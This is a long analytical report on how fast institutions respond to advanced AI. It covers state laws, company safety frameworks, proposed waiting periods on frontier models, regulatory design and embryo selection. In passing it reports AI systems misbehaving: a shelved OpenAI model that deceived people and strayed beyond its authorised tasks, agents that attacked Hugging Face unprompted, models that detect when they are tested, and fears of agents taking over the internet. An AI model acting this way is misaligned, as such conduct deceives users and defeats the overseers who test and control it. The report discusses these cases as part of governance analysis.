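The American government's largest AI programme is meant to speed up the technology, which institutions can adapt to quickly without getting better at correcting its harms. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains 103 recommendations, with the declared aim of winning a race for global dominance. By August 2026, agencies had responded with new standards, grants, model evaluations and many requests for information, according to Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026).

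Britain's latest proposal is at an earlier stage than the accord. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international "Manchester Compact" to keep humans in control of AI. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office announced the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, and Britain will promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law. The government first said in July 2024 that it would seek legislation on the most powerful models.

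### State laws and the fight over pre-emption

American states have passed binding rules on advanced AI, but Congress has not. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. Since January 2026, the California law has required large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

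These laws rely heavily on plans that the companies write themselves. A company can update its plan without waiting for the legislature, but a vague plan contains few commitments that the company could violate.

Many AI companies want Congress to override, or pre-empt, the state laws with a single national policy. They argue that 50 sets of rules would be expensive to follow and would slow American companies down. Opponents reply that Congress might remove the states' rules without agreeing on any of its own. The cost argument is weak for the California and New York laws, because New York's governor had her state's law amended to match California's more closely. It is stronger for the many other state AI laws, which cover subjects such as hiring and deepfakes.

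Attempts in Congress to pre-empt state AI laws have so far failed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot itself repeal them.

Federal replacements were still only proposals in 2026. By June, House members were circulating *The Great American AI Act discussion draft*. Mills reports that in September two senators introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board, with fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, so a new majority will take up the question in January 2027.

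### Companies as institutions

A company can change its own rules without a legislature's approval. Anthropic published a framework for managing the risks of its most advanced models in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within the next eight months. These frameworks set out which dangerous capabilities a company will test for and what safeguards it will require if it finds them. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

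The clearest sign that such rules can affect a decision came in September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

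OpenAI found this problem and acted on it before the public could use the model, faster than any regulator in the table could have. It stood to gain a lot from releasing the model, so withholding it is evidence of restraint. But the sacrifice was limited, because OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company can also use an unreleased model internally, where it could still cause harm.

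OpenAI alone set the standard and judged whether the model met it. Since April 2025, its framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so competition could weaken the rules when they matter most. The tests may also become less informative. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, which could cause developers to miss dangerous capabilities.

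California's law makes these promises harder to break, because a large developer now risks a fine if it ignores its own published framework. The developer can still change the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons.

### Noticing, deciding and redistributing

Liu divides governance lag into three parts. Observational lag is the time until officials can reliably see what a technology is doing. Institutional lag is the time from a confirmed warning to a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time until help reaches the people who have lost out. Liu developed these terms for robots, but they apply to other AI too.

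Liu also sets a strict test for a response, which must change an enforceable duty, begin a formal review, start a funded programme or deliver material support. By this test, the AI Office's requests for information count, but the White House accord and the Manchester Compact do not. Although a formal review counts as a response, the time an institution takes to adapt is measured until something changes in practice.

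Governments have had the most success in reducing the delay in noticing new developments. Testing institutes can examine some models before release, and California requires companies to report serious incidents within days. These arrangements mainly cover the models themselves, and officials know much less about how AI affects work. Liu gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while people continue to pick and pack them. Every worker still has a job, so the change doesn't appear in unemployment figures, even if hours and pay fall.

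Governments vary widely in how long they take to decide on a response. The US government took about two months to respond to Mythos with a voluntary review, while the EU took 39 months to pass a comprehensive law. Much of the difference arises because lawmakers must agree on definitions, penalties and exemptions before passing such a law, whereas a government can invite companies to cooperate without settling these questions.

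Redistribution has hardly begun. Liu compared the EU AI Act, China's 2026 standards for humanoid robots and several international standards, and found that none provides timely support for workers who lose out. Existing welfare systems don't cover everyone and usually respond only after people lose their jobs. This may not matter much while AI's effect on employment is small, but unemployment could rise faster than governments can set up new programmes. In Germany, it rose from just under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than six million by early 1932, in less time than the EU needed to pass the AI Act. Liu stresses that slow institutions were only one of several causes of the political collapse that followed.

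Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, adds that money, infrastructure, capability and regulation move at different speeds. Investors may finance data centres, and companies and public agencies may come to depend on them, before officials have decided what rules they want. By then the rules will be harder to impose. Herrera offers this as a framework rather than a measured result, but it describes how a decision could come too late even without an accident.

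### Speed and durability

Governments have responded quickly by historical standards. EU legal duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The guidelines on recombinant DNA took about as long, while US federal car safety standards took seven decades. This comparison makes governments look somewhat better than they should, because the earlier rules required physical changes to products, whereas most AI rules so far require companies to assess risks and disclose information. Nobody has yet shown that any of the AI rules has reduced harm, which would be hard to show so soon.

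The quickest responses have also been the easiest to undo. Biden issued his order 11 months after ChatGPT's release, and Trump revoked it in a day. OpenAI can rewrite its framework at any time, and the six companies could leave the White House accord without breaking any law. The EU took 39 months to pass its Act, but even postponing part of it took eight months and a vote in Parliament. There are too few cases to call this a rule, and the ban on nudifier apps is an exception because it was both fast and binding. The EU could add that ban in under a year because it already had a law to attach it to and officials to enforce it.

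## Slowing AI or speeding up institutions

Gary Marchant, an American scholar of law and technology, argued in 2011 that there are two basic ways to close the gap between technology and the law: slow the technology down, or make the legal system better at adapting to it. Judging from history, he thought the first was highly unlikely, especially for technologies with great economic, psychological or military value, so he concentrated on the second.

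Slowing AI progress and shortening the institutional lag by the same factor have the same arithmetic effect, because growth during the lag depends on how many doubling times fit into it. At the recent pace, time horizons would grow about 1,800-fold during a 39-month lag. Halving either the speed of AI progress or the lag would cut that growth to about 43-fold, and halving both would cut it to about 6.5-fold (2^(19.5/7.2)).

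AI has economic and military value, so by Marchant's reasoning it should be among the hardest technologies to slow. But in 2026 many of the people building it began asking for a slower pace.

### The case for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that the world would have that option if it needed more time, but they didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

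The signatories wanted government help because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A company that slows down while its rivals carry on loses customers without making the world much safer. No company or country has a good reason to go first, even though all of them might prefer a slower race.

Amodei made a more definite proposal in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that slowing AI in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought that an extra year or two spent making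 models safe before they became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, or even a training run, if the risk was unacceptable. Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

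The newest part of the plan is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company's researchers could use a model much better than its previous one to help develop a successor. They could still use the old model during the wait, which a government agency could lengthen. This is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps to build the next.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company used the time to move staff to security work and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that an AI company can use a few extra weeks well.

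### How much time a wait would buy

The delay would be much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for. Two analyses used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much later certain milestones would arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) covers the automation of AI research and of office work, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers superintelligence.

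| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

A 60-day wait delays superintelligence by more than 60 days because it applies to one model after another. It adds less than 60 days per model, though. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers carry on in the meantime with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model from 60 days earlier has about two thirds of the newest model's horizon.

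These estimates are uncertain, and their agreement is not independent confirmation because they come from the same model. Lifland also generously assumed that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. If a company had to wait only after a major new model, it could avoid much of the delay by making many minor ones.

Anthropic's postponement of training has even less effect in this model. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, while conceding that this is probably a slight underestimate. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can lose its commercial lead in six weeks without much effect on when anyone builds a dangerous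 system.

Some critics want a complete stop. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to about 50 km/h. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed Amodei's proposed speed to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

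### What an institution can finish in 60 to 90 days

A government could not normally make a new rule in that time. American agencies generally give the public about 60 days to comment on an important regulation, and must usually publish the final version at least 30 days before it takes effect. Those two steps alone take about 90 days, which leaves no time to write the rule or read the comments. The EU took eight months just to amend its AI Act.

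Inspection is more realistic. METR's assessment inside Anthropic took 77 days, so a similar one would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission approved new circuit breakers within five weeks of the Flash Crash, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to AI companies within about a month of gaining its powers. All three organisations already had their staff, and the two public bodies already had their legal powers.

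A waiting period would therefore be most useful to a country that already had a capable regulator. Inspectors could examine each new model before it began to help build the next, and keep it out of use if they found something wrong. Without such a regulator, the company would wait 60 days and then carry on. This is a good argument for Amodei's proposal to combine the wait with outside testing and a power to block models.

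### Objections to slowing down

#### Regulatory capture

In early December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all called for strict limits on the same day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which happens when companies bend regulation to serve their own interests. He had already described the alarm about AI as a political ploy by the major companies, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

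Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a similar suspicion but starts from the opposite position. Karpf wants AI companies regulated but doesn't trust them to police themselves, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. The company was also about to sell shares to the public.

The details of the plan are evidence against the charge of capture. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*), so small competitors would escape most of the cost. Amodei also opposes broad pre-emption of state law, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even if they have followed the rules. A company that wanted the law to protect it would normally ask for the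 opposite. But a rival that reached the frontier later would face rules that today's leading companies had helped to write, so Congress would be unwise to let those companies set the thresholds.

Karpf's distrust of voluntary restraint looks well founded. Amodei recommends that the law require at least 60 days, but his company has promised 14. The employees' statement would also lead us to expect this, because a company that waits alone bears all the disadvantages of waiting.

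#### Antitrust law

American competition law makes it risky for companies to slow down together. On September 18, 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly backing Amodei's September proposal, and that slower progress would make subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks about slowing down "or at least enable" them.

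The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A law requiring every company to wait would therefore avoid their complaint. The companies could reach their own agreement in days, but it might be illegal, and Congress shows little urgency to pass a law. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings in September ran into "political intransigence in Washington".

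#### Rivalry with China

Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A four-month delay would use up a third to two thirds of that lead. He proposes to protect the lead with tighter export controls on advanced chips, and also wants the United States and China to cooperate on safety. They have begun to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Lifland considers this inadequate, because making superintelligent AI safe could take many years and the American lead is much shorter. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei and Lifland thus disagree mainly about how long the safety work will take, which matters because the United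 States may be able to delay alone for a year and keep its lead, but not for ten years.

Any agreement would need verification. Anthropic has suggested the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American. Inspectors could count missiles and watch soldiers destroy them, but a forbidden research project looks much like any other work in a data centre. Lifland favours limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which might be easier to measure than whether they had used a particular model too soon. Inspectors would still have to distinguish research from ordinary use.

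#### Lost benefits

Slower progress could also lead to more deaths. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If he is right, even a four-month delay would let some patients die who might have lived.

The waiting period limits this loss, because it restricts only the use of a new model to improve future ones. Hospitals and drug discovery laboratories could still use the new model. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that slowing AI would ultimately make progress faster by making it smoother. Nuclear power offers some support for this, since fear of accidents held the industry back in many countries. But the argument holds only if a serious accident is likely without the delay and the delay is long enough to prevent one.

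### Acting fast in an emergency

Speeding up institutions avoids most of these objections. A country can do it without its rivals' agreement, and patients don't have to wait longer for new treatments. But Marchant thought American legal institutions were becoming slower, partly because agencies had to produce more and more analysis to satisfy Congress and survive lawsuits. In emergencies, the same institutions can sometimes move very fast.

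By the time Franklin Roosevelt became president on March 4, 1933, most states had closed their banks or limited withdrawals to stop panicking depositors from emptying them. Two days later he closed every bank in the country. Congress met on March 9 and passed the Emergency Banking Act the same day. The House debated it for about 40 minutes, and most members had not seen a printed copy. Banks that officials judged sound began to reopen on March 13, and over the following weeks people brought back much of the cash they had withdrawn.

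Congress needed only a day to act because much of the work was already done. Officials at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve had spent weeks preparing emergency measures under the previous president, Herbert Hoover, and several of them stayed on to help the new administration. Roosevelt had closed the banks under a wartime law from 1917, and the government already had examiners who knew how to judge a bank's accounts.

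Covid-19 vaccines took longer but depended even more on earlier work. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 2, less than 11 months later. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, had taken about four years in the 1960s. Researchers had been working on the underlying technology, messenger RNA, since the 1990s, and had learned from related viruses which protein to target and how to keep it stable. In 2004, the US Congress had also created a general procedure for authorising medical products in emergencies.

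Governments and companies saved time on Covid vaccines in 2020 mainly by doing things at once that they would usually do in turn. They built factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked, and accepted that they might waste the money. They still ran large trials, and American regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the final dose for at least half of the participants. The trials also finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that enough participants soon fell ill to show whether the vaccines worked.

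Governments might have less experience and evidence to draw on in an AI emergency than they had in the banking crisis of 1933. By then, officials had seen many bank runs, and depositors queuing in the street made the crisis obvious. Nobody has experience of an AI system that copies itself across thousands of computers, and the first signs might be hard to recognise. Governments can still make some preparations, such as drafting emergency laws, deciding who may order a data centre to shut down, and practising with the companies that would have to obey.

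### Removing delays in advance

Legislators can also design ordinary regulation to move faster. The main proposals remove different delays, and most have a record in other fields.

#### Standing powers

Regulators that already have the power to act don't have to wait for a new law. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was able to ground the plane within three days because it already had the authority. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), published in June, uses the FAA as a model for regulating AI, with mandatory tests and the power to block or reverse a release.

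The same case shows that a regulator with the power to act in three days can still wait for months if it misjudges the danger. Another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia more than four months earlier. After that crash, the FAA's own analysis suggested that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault while Boeing worked on a repair, but it didn't ground the aircraft. The two crashes killed 346 people.

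#### Rules triggered by test results

Lawmakers can also make decisions faster by agreeing beforehand how to respond to certain test results. Stock market circuit breakers work like this, so nobody has to debate whether a fall is large enough to stop trading. An AI law could require stronger security for any model that passed a specified test of hacking ability.

A trigger causes problems when the measure it refers to changes. In 1990 Congress wrote a schedule of increasingly strict duties for American cities with too much ozone in their air, and tied it to the ozone standard of the time. The government replaced that standard in 1997, which led to years of lawsuits over how to apply the schedule. AI tests become outdated much faster, so a law that uses them as triggers would have to let someone update them without another vote.

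AI test results are also less clear than share prices. Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is so poor that disputed judgments about blocking models are unavoidable, but would still rather leave them to the government than to the companies. Automatic triggers therefore suit narrow abilities, such as breaking into a standard test network, better than general questions, such as whether a model is safe.

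#### Expiry clauses

An expiry clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so a bad rule doesn't stay in force just because the legislature is slow to repeal it. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that a great many substances cause cancer at high enough doses, but Congress didn't revise the rule for pesticide residues until 1996. An expiry date would have forced Congress to reconsider the rule much sooner. An expiry clause can also make a law easier to pass, because opponents know they will get another chance to defeat it.

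A useful law with an expiry date may lapse because legislators can't agree to renew it. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, after ten years, when Congress did not renew it. For AI, legislators could set expiry dates for detailed technical rules but make the regulator and its powers permanent.

#### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tries out a new product on a limited number of customers while a regulator watches and relaxes some of the usual rules. The regulator gets evidence about how the product works sooner, before it has to write rules for everyone. Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known sandbox in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that companies raised about 15% more capital after joining it. This is evidence that sandboxes help companies, but it doesn't show that they lead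 to better or faster rules.

A regulatory sandbox works only if it can contain the harm. A regulator can limit a financial app to 1,000 customers and make the company compensate them for losses, but it can't do the same for a model whose weights are public.

#### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose to remove the delay caused by governments having too few experts and writing detailed rules themselves. The government would set required results, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to choose and pay one of these regulators. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would revoke the licence of any that failed to produce the required results.

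Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. In the 1840s, American steamboat owners paid their own inspectors, who were often careless or corrupt. More recently, the FAA left much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking the regulators' results. That could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for officials to compare regulators. It would not work for rare catastrophes, because careless and careful regulators would have the same perfect record until the first disaster. For those risks, the government would need to inspect the regulators' methods itself, which requires the expertise the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

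### Using AI to speed up government

#### Forecasting

Governments could notice problems sooner if they had better forecasts, and AI now forecasts about as well as the best people. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that this was the first time an AI had won.

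A separate comparison by Metaculus, the forecasting site that runs the cup, ended in a statistical tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August. The gap was about as small in spring 2026, but it had been 20 points a year earlier. The tie fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that trained teams are already close to the limit of accuracy.

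AI would be useful to governments even if it never became more accurate than people, because a bot can update thousands of forecasts every day, far more than ten professionals could. A ministry could have a bot estimate how likely each of a hundred known risks is to cause harm within a year, then assign its few experts to the risks whose estimates are rising.

Contest results are weaker evidence about the questions that matter most to lawmakers. Metaculus asks about events with a clear outcome and a deadline. A legislature wants to know what will happen if it passes a bill and what will happen if it doesn't. It can only do one, so nobody can check the other forecast.

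#### Drafting and negotiation

AI can also draft laws, compare them with existing ones and summarise what the public thinks of them. This would save officials a lot of work, but probably less time than it seems. The EU spent most of the 39 months on its AI Act getting institutions and governments to agree. A faster first draft can't shorten that part, which limits the total time saved (Amdahl's law). AI can also add to officials' work, and they may need AI just to handle the submissions that other people generate with it. In 2017 American regulators received more than 22 million comments on their plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later found that almost 18 million were fake, and that one 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million of them with simple software.

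There is some evidence that AI can help people agree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested an AI mediator on small groups in Britain who disagreed about political questions. The system read each person's opinion, wrote a statement for the group, and revised it after the members criticised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views were closer together afterwards. But they had nothing to lose by agreeing. Members of a parliament have to satisfy voters, donors and party leaders, and they often understand each other well but want different things.

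### Who makes the decision

A government that used AI in these ways would depend on the technology it was trying to control. The systems might make mistakes officials couldn't detect, or favour the companies that built them. People have also begun to disagree openly about how much authority AI should have.

On November 25, 2026, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. The article also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about giving AI life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic replied that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to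 AI* quotes Amodei as calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will, though Axios stood by its report. Amodei said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

Amodei's distinction is useful but hard to apply to government, where much of the work consists of tasks such as summarising evidence, drafting clauses and recommending which companies to inspect. If officials accept every summary, draft and recommendation, the AI system is governing in practice, even though nobody decided that it should. A better test is whether officials can tell when the system is wrong, and whether they ever overrule it.

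Forecasting is one of the safer uses of AI because anyone can compare a forecast with what happened and stop using a system that does badly. Officials can also check a summary against a random sample of its source documents. Advice on whether a risk is acceptable is much harder to check, because there may be no right answer to compare it with. AI has also made less progress on such judgments. Governments would therefore do well to leave those decisions to people, and to avoid using a company's own model to assess that company. Using a rival's model would help only partly, since the two models might share weaknesses.

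### Why deliberation takes time

Some delays serve a purpose. Amodei himself accepts that governments are often slow for good reasons, because they have "grave powers" that they shouldn't use hastily. Consultation lets the people affected by a rule point out mistakes, and they may be more willing to obey it if someone has listened to them. Courts also need more time to hear both sides than to hear only the government.

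Laws passed in a hurry can also last a long time. The Emergency Banking Act widened the president's powers over gold. Four weeks later, Roosevelt used them to make Americans hand in most of their gold coins and bars, and they couldn't freely own gold again until the end of 1974. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks, and the government later relied on one of its sections to secretly collect the phone records of millions of Americans. That section had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it several times before ending the bulk collection in 2015. Most citizens didn't know how the government was using the law until 2013, so the renewals gave them little chance to object.

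How much deliberation a decision needs depends partly on how easily people can undo it. An order to stop using a model for 60 days does limited damage if it turns out to be unnecessary. A legislature could let a regulator issue such an order at once, provided the regulator publishes its reasons and gets approval from a court or the legislature for anything longer. But no later decision can reverse the release of a model's weights. The government can take as long as it needs to decide whether to permit a release if the company has to wait for the answer, as American drug companies have had to since Congress tightened the 1938 drug law in 1962.

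## Genetic and other biological enhancement

Cognitive enhancement means raising human mental ability by genetic, medical or technical means. It would change the people who run institutions, whereas waiting periods and faster procedures leave them as they are. Hawking favoured enhancement in 2001, and its supporters now include some of the people most worried about AI.

### Why smarter people might help

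Nick Bostrom gave a simple version of the argument in a 2008 essay, *Three Ways to Advance Science*. Suppose someone invents a cheap, safe drug that improves thinking by 1%. Hardly any user would notice, but if all of the world's ten million scientists took it, research would speed up about as much as if 100,000 more scientists had joined them.

In *Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), Bostrom and Anders Sandberg added that much of the benefit would go to other people, since anyone can use a discovery once someone has made it. They also noted that regulators approve medicines to treat diseases, so a company has no clear route to approval for a drug that helps healthy people think.

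Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, expected that parents choosing embryos for intelligence would have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next 50 years. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen wants much larger gains, and asks in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* how to produce many people who are very good at solving difficult problems. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), Benson-Tilsen expects such gains to make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely, but invites counterarguments.

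One counterargument is that smarter people would also build dangerous AI sooner. Enhancement lowers the risk only if it helps people control AI more than it helps them build it. That is possible, because making AI safe may depend on hard conceptual work while AI systems already do a growing share of the engineering. But AI companies can pay more than regulators, so they would probably hire many of the most able people.

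The history of regulation gives another reason for doubt. Americans waited seven decades for car safety standards mainly because of politics, and the directors of the British asbestos company understood Richard Doll's findings and tried to suppress them. Intelligence helps most when nobody yet knows that something is harmful, as with CFCs before 1974, and less when people know about the harm and profit from it.

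### How embryo selection works

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that companies already sell. It adds a step to in vitro fertilisation (IVF):

1. A woman takes hormones so that several eggs mature at once, and a clinic collects and fertilises them.
2. After five or six days, the clinic removes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA.
3. Software adds up the effects of thousands or millions of genetic variants. It weights each variant by how strongly it went with higher test results in earlier studies. The total is called a polygenic score.
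4. The parents choose an embryo, and the clinic transfers it to the womb.

Clinics have long tested embryos for serious conditions such as cystic fibrosis. The company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen with polygenic scores in 2021, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

The average gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

gain = *E*ₙ × *s*.

Here *E*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It is 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten. The other term, *s*, is the standard deviation of the predicted scores among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and siblings show about half the genetic variance of the whole population. If the polygenic score explains a share *r*² of the differences in IQ, then

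*s* = 15 × √(*r*²/2).

Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*, used a score that explained 4.3% of the differences. That makes *s* about 2.2 points, so the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 2.2 ≈ 3.4 points. Their simulations with real genomes gave a slightly lower gain of about 3 points. They also note that a typical IVF cycle yields only about five usable embryos.

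More accurate scores give larger gains:

| Source of the accuracy estimate | Share of IQ differences explained | Gain from best of 5 | Gain from best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 score | 4.3% | 2.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Gusev, public scores | 4.9% | 2.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Gusev, upper limit | 14% | 4.6 points | 6.1 points |
| Nucleus Genomics, 2026 | 19% | 5.4 points | 7.1 points |
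| Shulman and Bostrom, 2014 | 50% | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |

The 2014 projection was higher because it assumed that scientists could read everything relevant in an embryo's genes. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) describes how Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples whose children's IQs had a standard deviation of 7.5 points. The post included a forecast that scientists would find the relevant genes within five to ten years. Ten years later, even the company's figure for ten embryos is less than two thirds of the projection.

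Producing more embryos doesn't help much. Going from ten to 1,000 would only about double the gain, because *E*ₙ rises from 1.54 to 3.24.

For a single child, the gain is small compared with the variation the score can't predict. Karavani and colleagues give a formula for the range that should contain 95% of children. If a couple's children would average 100, and the parents choose the best of ten embryos with a score that explains 19% of the differences in IQ, the child's IQ will probably fall between about 81 and 134. In a test on families with up to 20 grown children, the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them, although scores for height are much more accurate than scores for IQ.

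### What companies sell and what geneticists found

Nucleus Genomics, an American company, launched its embryo-testing service in June 2025 under the slogan "Have your best baby". It now offers to screen embryos for about 2,000 diseases and to predict height, body mass index and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* (2026).

In September 2026, Nucleus calculated that the highest and lowest of ten embryos would differ by 14.3 IQ points on average. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that this difference isn't the gain from choosing the highest. The gain over an average embryo is about 7.2 points, almost exactly what the formula gives. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev objects to comparing the best embryo with the worst, because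 no parent without the test would deliberately choose the worst.

The companies and their critics therefore agree about the formula but disagree about how well the scores work. Polygenic scores partly reflect a family's circumstances, which don't differ between embryos of the same parents. Lin and colleagues studied 3,306 pairs of non-identical twins in *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs*. About half of the scores' predictive power for cognitive and educational traits came from differences between families, according to a summary on the RIOT IQ forum. The gain from selecting an embryo is proportional to the square root of the share of differences that a score explains, so halving that share reduces the gain by about 30%.

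Nucleus says it tested its score on about 40,000 siblings, which avoids much of this problem. But its 19% is above 14%, the most Gusev thinks any score of this kind could explain. That limit comes from a large study of siblings and may be too low, because a later preprint reported an error in how the study inferred siblings' genes (reference page *Sasha Gusev*).

Noisy IQ tests could explain some of the disagreement too. Many genetic studies use a British test with 13 questions and a two-minute limit, and when people take it twice, their results correlate at only about 0.6. If a genetic score explains 14% of the differences in results on this test, it explains about 23% of the differences in the underlying ability (0.14/0.6), so the 19% figure could be correct. Nobody can check that figure directly yet, because the children whose parents used these genetic scores are too young for a reliable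 IQ test.

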